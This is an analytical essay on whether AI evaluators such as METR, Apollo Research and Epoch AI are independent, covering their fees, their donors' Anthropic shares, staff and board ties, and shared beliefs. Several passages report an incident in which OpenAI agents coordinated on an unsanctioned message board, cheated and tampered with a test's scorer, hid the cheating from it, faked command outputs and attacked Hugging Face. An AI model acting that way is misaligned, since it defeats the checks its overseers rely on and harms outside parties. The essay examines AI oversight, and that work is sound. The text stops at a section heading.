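Apollo cites other industries to justify market-rate fees. It wants AI evaluation to develop into a field like the larger, established ones, and in many of those the inspected company pays the inspector, as a listed company pays its auditor. Apollo doesn't regard this arrangement as permanently ideal, and asks for these fees until the field reaches a state in which "other mechanisms may be promising".

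Evaluations can also be expensive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of the company's staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years. METR's best-paid staff member earned $243,560 in 2024. At that rate, salaries for such a project would come to nearly half a million dollars, excluding office costs. If developers don't pay for work like this, donors have to, and a charitable foundation then subsidizes product testing for some of the richest companies in the world. Epoch gives a similar reason for its own prices, saying it doesn't want to subsidize its partners inadvertently.

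Developers also benefit from the evaluations they pay for. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one hoped to find. It seems odd for a company to get this protection for free when it pays its lawyers and accountants.

METR argues for refusing payment on the grounds that independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps make that research accurate. The freedom to choose questions may matter more than the accuracy, though people usually discuss the accuracy, because a client pays for an answer to its own question. METR found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, and these measurements have become central to forecasts of AI's effects. It also ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers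 consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A company that sells coding tools would have had little reason to commission that trial, and an evaluator that depended on fees from such companies might never have had time to run it.

Because METR refuses fees, it can offer staff only what its donors will support. It needs people who understand frontier research well enough to find flaws in a developer's safety arguments, but the developers want to hire the same people, and their pay offers have risen sharply. Gyges complained that METR is too small to check Anthropic, and refusing fees is probably part of the reason. Market-rate fees from the five developers that have worked with METR on risk assessments could pay for a much bigger team.

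The disagreement is about how much a fee would distort the evaluator's judgement. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the result, which rules out the crudest arrangement, in which a developer pays only for a pass. But Apollo could still hope for another contract, and a developer that dislikes a report can pay in full and hire someone else next time.

The comparison with established industries is weakest on the number of clients. A large accounting firm has thousands, so losing one over a harsh audit barely affects its income. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If an evaluator earned equal fees from five of them, each would supply a fifth of its fee income, and an evaluator that offended two would have to lay people off. Even with thousands of clients, auditors have needed legal restraints. Since 2002, for example, US law has barred them from selling many kinds of consulting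 to listed companies they audit. To follow the model of a mature industry fully, Apollo would have to accept some similar limit on selling Watcher to developers.

METR has the better argument when the work is mainly meant to tell the public whether a particular developer can be trusted, at least while there are so few developers. Apollo's arrangement makes more sense for work that a company mainly uses itself, such as early advice on why a training method is making a model deceptive. If that advice is too gentle, the client has wasted its money, but outsiders aren't misled unless the company cites it publicly.

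Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one possible compromise, a six-week project that the nonprofit agreed to in November 2026. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace, but neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI. Transluce therefore doesn't profit from the job and has less to lose if OpenAI never invites it back, though its donors still have to pay the salaries. This works for a small team for six weeks, but permanent teams at half a dozen developers would need far more donated money.

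### What each model risks

METR's funding model protects it best against the suspicion that it goes easy on companies. It doesn't reassure people who think evaluators exaggerate the danger, and may make them more suspicious, since many of the remaining donors give because they take that danger seriously. Having many donors limits the influence of any one of them, but doesn't help much with this concern if they share the same fears.

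Apollo's incentives are more complicated, because it has clients and investors as well as philanthropic funders. Its clients want their models to look safe, and its investors want Watcher to sell. Watcher will sell best if companies are nervous about what their coding agents might do. Apollo could satisfy both groups by being gentle about a particular client's model and alarming about AI agents in general. Bass's jibe about organizations that sell the problem and then the solution was aimed at METR, but it fits Apollo better, because Apollo sells a monitoring product.

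None of this shows that Apollo has slanted a result. A monitoring company also has good reason to be accurate, since customers will drop a tool that keeps raising false alarms. But Apollo publishes its research on scheming long before anyone can check the predictions against experience, so market pressure will do much less to keep that research accurate.

Epoch's risk is losing a single funder, Coefficient Giving. The foundation could influence Epoch's conclusions without requesting or hinting at different ones, because everyone at Epoch can see from the donor list what would happen if the next grant didn't come. The foundation's money goes largely to general support, which leaves Epoch free to pick its own projects, and a grant as large as the one from October 2026 may pay for several years of work. Epoch's staff are probably freer to irritate their main donor now than they will be when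 that money starts to run out.

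## Do the evaluators' donors profit when AI developers succeed?

Coefficient Giving supplies most of Epoch AI's money, and the couple behind Coefficient were among Anthropic's earliest investors. METR has received grants financed by Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round. Critics call this a conflict of interest and suspect that evaluators will protect the companies whose shares fund their work. Someone who funds an evaluator and also owns shares in a developer has a *donor's stake*. Several donors have had one, but the flow of money from the shares to the evaluator is much better documented for Epoch than for METR, the evaluator critics usually accuse.

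### The Moskovitz stake

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from selling them, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put the stake at $500 million and wrote that the nonprofit would reinvest the returns.

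It is less clear which nonprofit holds the shares. In his September 2026 post on X, Bass wrote that it was Good Ventures Foundation, the couple's grantmaking foundation, and that the stake had grown to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He may well be right, but the couple have not confirmed it, and two months after the post their spokesman declined to tell the Times the nonprofit's name.

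His figure for the stake is believable. Sixteen months from early 2025 is roughly June 2026, when Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion, so a $7.7 billion stake would have been about 0.8% of the company. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, 0.8% is worth about $12 billion. The stake is worth less if the nonprofit has sold shares or Anthropic has issued many new ones.

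Bass also says that Anthropic shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. Coacci reported in November 2025 that the couple had put about $10 billion into Good Ventures. If Good Ventures also holds the Anthropic stake, and the value of its other assets hasn't changed much, the stake was about 44% of the total when it was worth $7.7 billion and about 55% at the November valuation. These estimates are crude, but the stake is probably about half of the portfolio.

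Coefficient advises Good Ventures on its grants, so Epoch's budget has a fairly direct connection to Anthropic's share price. That connection is partly an inference, because no public record shows that gains on Anthropic shares paid for any of Epoch's grants, and most of what Coefficient has given away so far came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Facebook's parent company, Meta, is also a frontier developer. Critics rarely mention that any Meta shares the couple still hold give them a stake in a competitor of Anthropic.

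Apollo Research received its two grants from the same source in 2023 and 2024, before the couple moved their Anthropic shares and before most of the rise in the shares' value.

### Other donors with shares

When Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. Schmidt's fortune comes largely from Google, whose DeepMind models METR has assessed, and his Schmidt Sciences now supports both METR and Epoch. The 2021 announcement doesn't show whether any of these investors has kept the shares.

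Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records that the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted METR $548,000 in 2025, mostly in matching funds, and lists Tallinn as the source. The grant equals about 4% of METR's 2024 income, so METR would notice the loss of such a grant but could survive it.

METR also thanks "individuals from Jane Street". Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC (2026), lists Jane Street among the significant investors in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. The donors gave as individuals, and they might be junior traders or partners who share in the firm's profits. In either case, Jane Street trades on such a large scale that its investment in Anthropic might hardly affect their income.

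MacKenzie Scott, one of the Audacious Project's donors, got her fortune from Amazon shares. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon may own up to 12% of Anthropic. But Scott's money may never have reached METR, so this connection is speculative.

Apollo announced the names of its investors in January 2026 but did not list what else they own. An investor with shares in both Apollo and an AI developer would have a clearer conflict of interest than any of METR's donors, because the investor could personally gain from a favourable report. Apollo could resolve this question by asking its investors whether they own shares in AI developers and publishing the answers.

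Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, most of METR's institutional donors may soon own a small stake in it through index funds, without having chosen to. Objecting to all such holdings would rule out nearly every foundation as a donor. Only stakes large enough to change what a donor can afford are worth worrying about, and the Moskovitz stake is certainly one of them.

### Karnofsky and the staff's money

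Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving with Moskovitz and Tuna and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Karnofsky has said that through her he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

His job at Anthropic affects evaluators directly. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The February 2026 version recommends that leading developers commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. A founder of the largest funder of AI safety work therefore helped decide what sort of reviewer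 Anthropic would accept. He no longer works for Coefficient, and the rule he helped write is sensible, but an outsider could reasonably wonder how freely an organization that depends on Coefficient's money would criticize the policy.

Karnofsky himself pointed out a further problem. He wrote that many Anthropic employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company. The sums could be enormous:

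- Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the share offering, Pollard reports.
- The company matches employees' gifts of shares, at rates of up to three to one according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.
- Anthropic also planned to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. With the earlier pledges, this would dedicate about 20% of the company to public benefit, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported. At the November valuation, 20% is $300 billion.

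Most of this money will go to other causes, such as global health, and some of it may never arrive because the founders can withdraw their pledge, as the title of Canelakes's article suggests. Many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so little of the money has reached anyone yet. It can't have paid for the findings evaluators have already published, though the hope of receiving it could have influenced those findings.

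METR bans gifts made by AI developers' employees or at their direction, but these employees' money could still reach METR through other funders. METR takes money from Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and from the Astralis Foundation, and Transformer expects both organizations to benefit from giving by Anthropic staff. If an Anthropic engineer gave $1 million to a general AI safety fund at Longview, Longview's grantmakers could then choose to support METR. METR's rule, as worded, doesn't seem to forbid that grant, because the engineer never directed the money to METR.

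Anthropic staff may also give through Coefficient. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth. Coefficient invites donors looking to give more than $250,000 a year. Part of Epoch's future funding could come from people who work at Anthropic, and Epoch would see only Coefficient's name on the grant.

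| Who holds or held the shares | Evaluator | What is documented | What is inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna, through a nonprofit | Epoch AI | Coefficient is Epoch's main donor | Whether gains on Anthropic shares pay for the grants |
| Moskovitz and Tuna, through a nonprofit | METR | METR doesn't list Coefficient as a supporter | Whether money arrives through pooled funds |
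| Jaan Tallinn | METR | Early investment in Anthropic; $548,000 grant in 2025 | Whether Tallinn still holds the shares |
| Jane Street | METR | The firm invested in Anthropic; individuals there support METR | Whether those individuals gain noticeably |
| Anthropic staff | METR | METR refuses their direct gifts | Whether future gifts reach it through Longview or Astralis |
| Investors in Apollo | Apollo Research | Investors' names | Whether they own shares in developers |

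### Can METR afford to harm Anthropic?

Bass believes that Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares. He says it is the dominant funder of what he calls the "Anthropic Network", a group of organizations that employ one another's former staff and share an ideology. He argues that METR depends on members of this network for money, and that many of METR's funders would collapse if Anthropic did, so METR can't publish anything that would seriously harm the company without risking its own funding.

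He adds that the same money supports the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI and publishes Transformer. A rising share price therefore funds both the alarm about AI and the evaluators, and Anthropic gains from the impression that its models are powerful. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, which is relevant to its coverage of Coefficient's grantees.

The early part of the argument is fairly well supported. Moskovitz and Tuna invested, the stake is now worth billions, and the Times calls Moskovitz the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety. Coefficient has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding in the field.

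Bass's argument is much weaker for METR, whose list of supporters includes neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures. The argument holds only if METR depends on organizations that depend on Good Ventures, and the public record doesn't show this.

It doesn't entirely rule it out either, because a grantmaker can send money through an intermediary. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, reports in *Financial Transparency* that it received about $11.8 million from Coefficient via the National Philanthropic Trust in July 2025, and another $3.6 million via the Silicon Valley Community Foundation that September. The Silicon Valley foundation's 2024 grant to METR could likewise have come from Coefficient, or from Tallinn, since the foundation also handles money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

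Even so, MATS named Coefficient alongside each intermediary. If Coefficient were a major secret donor to METR, METR would have to be leaving it off a public list that includes much smaller supporters. It's more plausible that some Good Ventures money has reached METR through a pooled fund, and that METR treats the pool as the donor. METR could find out by asking the pooled funds where their money came from.

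Coefficient's money has also supported work that METR took part in. In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might resist. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist then joined two METR researchers at OpenAI for six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Redwood, funded by a major Anthropic shareholder, was therefore investigating Anthropic's chief rival. If the donor's stake had biased the work, it would have made the investigators too harsh on OpenAI, whereas Bass worries about gentleness towards Anthropic, and nobody has shown that the stake had either effect.

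Even if Good Ventures did fund METR, Bass would be wrong that METR couldn't afford to harm Anthropic. If Anthropic's shares fell by 90%, a $12 billion stake would still be worth $1.2 billion, enough to cover METR's 2024 spending for about 145 years. The couple also have their Facebook money. Good Ventures might cut grants after such a loss, but it could keep funding METR.

A frightening report also wouldn't necessarily hurt the share price. If METR found that Anthropic's models were greatly accelerating AI research, many investors would be delighted by the same finding that worried safety researchers. A donor who cared only about the value of the shares might want METR to exaggerate the models' capabilities and play down the company's mistakes. This suspicion is better than Bass's because it is specific about which findings to distrust. It also applies more to Epoch, which mainly measures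 capabilities.

### The donors' replies

Moskovitz and Tuna do not seem to profit from shares they have already given to charity, so the cruder claim that they pay evaluators to protect their own fortune seems wrong. But Bass's argument is mainly about budgets. A foundation with $12 billion can support more people and projects than one with $500 million, and the people who work on those projects benefit when the foundation grows, even if its founders do not.

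A charitable donor can also own shares in a company without having any control over it. In the filing, Rijo found that two charities holding Anthropic shares had irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote them. These charities therefore profit when Anthropic grows but can't use those shares to vote for it to slow down.

A better reply is that these donors fund evaluation because they are afraid of AI. On the day of the stock market listing, Moskovitz told the Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". Slowing down would probably lower the value of the shares he had given away. He gave up nothing by making this statement, but a donor trying to raise the share price is unlikely to have said it.

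Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. This counts against Bass's claim that the network's members succeed or fail together, since some of its supposed members now criticize the company in public. These critics could still depend on money from Anthropic shares, which is awkward for them but doesn't amount to a conspiracy.

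Finally, grantmakers don't approve evaluators' findings, and Bass gives no example of a grantmaker trying to, though evaluators may guess which findings would please them. Grantmakers also choose which organizations to fund. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, and has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Grantmakers turn down most applicants and may reject a campaign group for many reasons, so her accusation is weak evidence about Coefficient's motives. But the concern is legitimate, because if funders with developer shares consistently preferred groups that help companies manage risk to groups that want to stop them, the field as a whole would be biased even if every funded evaluator were honest.

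### Budgets that follow share prices

None of these replies answers TNW's objection that independent scrutiny of frontier AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Even if everyone acts in good faith, developers' charitable shareholders have more to spend on scrutiny when the shares rise and less when they fall.

A model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe puts the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's staff at about $370 billion. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion, and Ransohoff notes that the figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. At the same 10% rate, halving the valuations would cut annual giving to about $18.5 billion. Only a small part of this money would go to evaluators, but if valuations fell, they would be competing with every other cause for a smaller total.

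TNW argues that a crash would shrink the budget for auditing AI just as the need for auditing grew. Whether the need would grow depends on why shares fell. If investors concluded that AI had stopped improving, there would be less risk to audit. But if shares fell after a serious accident, or because competition had destroyed profits, companies might cut safety spending and rush out new models, which would make outside scrutiny more important.

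The 2022 collapse of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange is a precedent. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading backer of effective altruism, and his Future Fund had promised grants to many organizations in the movement. Grantees lost money they had counted on, and some grants were clawed back. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares wouldn't be clawed back. But a grantee that had hired staff in expectation of a future gift could still be in trouble if the gift didn't arrive.

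An evaluator the size of METR could probably survive a crash, because its budget is small compared with its donors' wealth. A crash would threaten expansion more, since much of the money for permanent embedded teams might have to come from AI fortunes. An evaluator that hired during a boom would have to lay off staff in a slump, and if it foresaw this, it would have a mild interest in the boom continuing.

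Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he didn't think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He defended paying for scrutiny of AI as a natural role for philanthropy, because governments move slowly and, as he said of the companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He pointed out that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Coefficient has asked other funders to enter the field and correct its "blind spots", and Berger has said he doesn't expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role in the new philanthropy.

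He is right that somebody has to pay, and few funders were willing to when Coefficient started. But his answer fits the past better than the future, because Coefficient's money has come mostly from Facebook wealth and its next wave of donors may come largely from Anthropic. Berger has said that Coefficient might grow a lot because it wants to spend faster in response to these trends. If new funders' wealth also came from AI shares, they would reduce Coefficient's dominance without making total funding much steadier. A foundation could protect its own grants by selling its shares in developers and buying steadier assets, but it would then have less to spend on scrutiny if AI companies kept growing.

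## How closely are evaluators tied to developers and the AI safety community?

METR has close ties to AI developers. Its chief executive used to work at OpenAI, the founder of its parent organization recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and its staff share a workplace with employees of AI companies. Apollo Research and Epoch AI have fewer publicly known ties of this kind, though critics have also spent less time looking for them. Evaluators would still have these ties if all their money came from donors with no stake in AI.

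### Mapping the ties

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organizations that includes METR, published an open letter asking companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". In November 2026, Bak-Coleman asked in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* whether the Forum's own members fit that description. He drew an interactive map linking them to AI companies, billionaires and charities associated with effective altruism.

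Readers can trace each connection on Bak-Coleman's map to its source. He summarizes a simplified version by saying that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how we would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. He says he used AI extensively to build the map, calls it "by no means exhaustive" and invites corrections.

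A line on the map means two parties have, or once had, a documented relationship. It doesn't show how long ago a job ended, whether a grant was large enough to matter, or whether the person involved ever worked on an evaluation. Some real connections mean almost nothing, and someone could still draw a line for them. For example, according to Manifund, a platform for funding projects, METR once ran a 300-person hackathon at Mox, a venue that also hosts regular EA meetings. That would be enough to draw a line from METR to EA.

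A dense map is also easy to produce. If METR's 35 or so employees have each had three earlier employers, their careers alone could add about a hundred lines. A map of accounting firms and their clients might look just as dense, and Bak-Coleman doesn't make that comparison.

His argument about appearances is stronger. Under METR's policy, staff should write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. An outsider who saw all the ties together might well trust evaluators less, even if each one turned out to be harmless. But to judge whether the ties affect the work, we have to look at them individually.

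### Career moves

METR grew out of OpenAI's early safety research. Beth Barnes, its chief executive, worked at OpenAI in 2019 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Paul Christiano led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. Chris Painter, now METR's president, worked part-time with Barnes as a contractor on an OpenAI alignment project.

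People still move between METR and the companies it evaluates. Curi reported in September that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, cites his case and that of an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping to assess the company.

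The job talks are more worrying than the past employment. Someone who hopes to be hired by a developer has a reason to please it now, and developers can pay much more than a nonprofit. A former employee who has sold any shares they held has nothing more to gain from the company, and may even dislike it. Past employment can still bias people in subtler ways, because they may assume that the company's old practices are normal, or trust a former colleague's explanation when they should ask for the records.

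Staff also come from funders. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's best-known researchers, led the technical AI safety programme at what is now Coefficient Giving, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. Another member of METR's staff previously spent seven years at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Former grantmakers know what their old colleagues like to fund. This is useful to an organization that depends on donations, but slightly awkward if it wants to reach conclusions its donors don't expect.

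The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how closely connected this community is. Cotra worked on it with Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds. METR now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff.

Some people have worked for developers, funders and evaluators. Page Hedley runs Guidelight, another member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman notes that Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed Longview's AI programme, held a fellowship at an EA-funded research centre and co-founded an EA-funded forecasting institute. Others go into government. Michael Chen, formerly on METR's policy staff, now advises California's emergency services office on AI risks and safety incidents, according to MATS's *Michael Chen*.

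Epoch's alumni fit less well with the critics' picture of a movement trying to slow AI down. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, was once a fellow at Epoch, which is the sort of link Bak-Coleman would expect. But according to Manifund, Tamay Besiroglu co-founded both Epoch and Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work with AI, which such a movement would be unlikely to support.

### Marriage, friendship and a shared office

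METR says that Christiano, who is married to one of the lead Hugging Face investigators, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the investigation had ended. The public dates support this, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26 and news of the appointment appeared about two weeks later.

The reply does not include the date when Christiano and the foundation began talking. Few people join a board like this at two weeks' notice, so the talks may have overlapped with the investigation. If they did, the investigator's spouse was at least considering a senior position at the organization under investigation. Nobody has shown that the two overlapped, and METR could settle the question by saying when the foundation first approached Christiano.

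The report is unflattering to OpenAI. According to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test of hacking skill, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. But the investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It excluded the company's safeguards and its plans for fixing them, so the investigators never had to judge the subjects on which a wish to spare OpenAI's leadership would have shown most clearly.

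METR's reply also predates its more recent work with OpenAI. Christiano now sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and in November METR agreed to carry out an embedded assessment at the company. Christiano founded METR's former parent organization, so if METR finds fault with those practices, it will be criticizing something he helps oversee.

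Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of OpenAI's competitors. This is sensible because a person with a tie to one company could favour it by being harsh on its rivals. An evaluator that applied the same standard would keep an employee married to an OpenAI board member off its work on Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI.

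Recusal is less useful for managing the friendships that METR discloses, because METR can recuse one investigator over a marriage but not everyone who works at Constellation, the research centre it shares with employees of AI companies.

Sharing a building with developers helps an evaluator, because its staff may hear which internal tests the developers' own researchers distrust and so learn what to ask for. But they may also hear a company's explanation of an incident before they see any evidence, and find it harder to write harsh criticism of someone they will see the next morning. The harm would probably be in small things that conflict-of-interest forms don't cover, such as not asking a follow-up question.

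Readers who learn from METR's disclosure that evaluators and employees are friends still can't work out how much to discount a report, or whether strangers would have rated a "low" risk "moderate". A team without such friendships could review some of the same evidence and see whether it reached the same conclusion.

### Boards

Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce, which founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. METR and Transluce are two of the four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, so this connection makes OpenAI's assessors slightly less independent of one another, though a past advisory role is a weak tie. Anthropic's 2025 investment in Goodfire, another of the four, is a stronger tie because Goodfire will be assessing Anthropic's main rival.

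Daniel Kokotajlo, the first "mission director" on the board of Apollo Research, used to work at OpenAI and has been a prominent critic of it. His example shows that having worked for a developer does not necessarily make someone sympathetic to it.

Kokotajlo's mandate to put the mission first could help if investors wanted Apollo to soften a report to win a customer. It doesn't protect against exaggeration, because Apollo's mission is to reduce "extreme risks" from advanced AI and he is known for expecting such risks soon. A director who puts that mission first will have little reason to ask whether Apollo overestimates the danger. An evaluator that wanted to guard against both biases could give a similar seat to someone who knows the technology and thinks the fears are overblown.

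### Shared belief

Shared beliefs differ from the other ties because they don't require a relationship. If two evaluators who have never met both think that humanity could lose control of AI, they will probably test for similar things. Excluding everyone with friends at a developer would not remove this source of bias.

In practice, many evaluators acquired their beliefs in the same community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an "AI safety epistemic community", a group that builds knowledge together and shares ideas about what counts as good evidence. The paper argues that this community formed from overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future. It examines web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize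 competitions, and concludes that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. According to a seminar notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organizations, which ensures that their ideas keep reaching the wider debate.

People who read the same forums, trust the same forecasters and hire one another may have the same blind spots. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes this as a risk of "monoculture" and notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish enough of their material for outsiders to challenge their claims. Evaluators often can't do this because the material belongs to a developer.

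Some of the AI safety community's sharpest disagreements are about evaluators. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by someone who fears extinction from superintelligent AI, argues that evaluation became the community's flagship project and ended up helping AI companies. People who share a fear of AI therefore don't necessarily agree about METR or feel loyal to it.

The three organizations' missions also depend to different degrees on the belief that AI poses serious risks. METR gathers evidence about catastrophic risks, Apollo also aims to reduce them, and Epoch takes no position on whether AI progress is good. METR and Apollo would lose much of their purpose if AI systems turned out to be easy to control, but Epoch could continue its work.

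These beliefs can make an evaluator's findings misleading as a whole even when each finding is correct. Suppose a model has 20 serious faults related to loss of control and 20 related to everyday use, such as giving dangerous medical advice, and testers find two faults per year of staff time. An evaluator that spends nine years of staff time on control and one on everyday use will report 18 control faults and two everyday faults. A reader who took these as a fair sample would think control faults were nine times as common as everyday faults, when the model has equal numbers of both.

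A careful evaluator can warn readers that it looked mostly for one kind of fault, but it can't report the 18 everyday faults that nobody looked for. More transparency about individual tests won't help much, because someone has to fund the missing tests, which may have to come from people with different concerns.

Evaluators recruited from AI safety or AI ethics will naturally start with the problems their own field studies. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned their concerns into five research problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. AI ethics research developed largely separately, with its own motives and scope.

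The safety community's list has held up quite well, though, at least in some cases. Investigators found that agents most often joined the Hugging Face attack to learn how the test's scoring system worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it, which is large-scale reward hacking. METR also used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits as something AI would eventually be able to do, but removed the example because AI systems can now do it.

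Alongside the alarming results, the investigators published a finding that people worried about scheming might not have expected. The agents went to great lengths to disguise their cheating from the automatic scorer, but according to Greenblatt they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Belief is fairly safe when it leads people to run a test that could prove them wrong, and more damaging when it leads them to ignore a risk, because they then never see a result that could correct them.

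### Does the expertise exist only inside this network?

Defenders of these ties usually say that few people understand frontier models and most of them know one another. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* wrote that "Expertise is unfortunately rare" and thought critics should attack specific decisions by evaluators instead of inferring harm from their personal connections.

This is good advice when outsiders can see the decisions. Anyone who doubts a trend Epoch published can look at the data, so its staff's friendships hardly matter. But when readers can't check the reasoning, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed, they have to decide how far to trust the evaluators, and the evaluators' ties are among the few things they can look up.

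Government hiring provides some support for the claim that expertise is scarce. Governments had strong reasons to find evaluators from outside the industry, yet Britain's AI Security Institute appointed Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, as a research director, and its American counterpart hired Christiano. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes Irving as formerly of the institute. Perhaps nobody else could do these jobs, or perhaps the governments asked people in the network whom to hire. Either way, a government evaluator doesn't necessarily provide an outside opinion.

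METR's hiring weakens the defence. Nikola Jurkovic, who helped write its review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, came to METR straight from an undergraduate degree. Wijk, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, came partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Evidently a capable newcomer can learn the work at an evaluator within a few years, without a previous career at a developer.

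Both men had been active in the AI safety community before METR hired them, which was typical of its staff. Around the time Cotra joined, only two or three employees had previously held full-time jobs in technical AI safety, but at least a dozen had spent years around the community as research fellows, grantmakers or student organizers. Most of them seem to have gained an interest in the problem and some early training from the community, more than long professional experience. Evaluators could try to recruit equally capable people who doubt the danger, but such people may not want to spend their careers measuring something they don't believe in.

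Some evaluators come from other backgrounds, but each has limitations. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, and Bak-Coleman names it as an exception to the pattern he found. Accenture has long experience with large companies and no roots in the AI safety community, but Anthropic is its client. Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many evaluations neglect how much a model's answers vary with the prompt, which an ordinary software tester could measure without having a view on whether AI might cause human extinction.

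The expertise defence is therefore stronger for some tasks than for others. In the Hugging Face investigation, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked command outputs, where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Working out what the agents were doing required people who knew how such systems reason and cheat, and there may be very few such people outside this network. The agreement excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, but answering it would be closer to a normal security audit. Security firms routinely do that work for banks and hospitals, and many of their auditors have no ties to METR.

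## What power do developers hold over evaluators they do not pay?

Even an auditor with no ties to METR would need a developer's permission to see anything important. Developers can therefore change a report in several ways without paying for it or asking for a different conclusion.

### Choosing the evaluator

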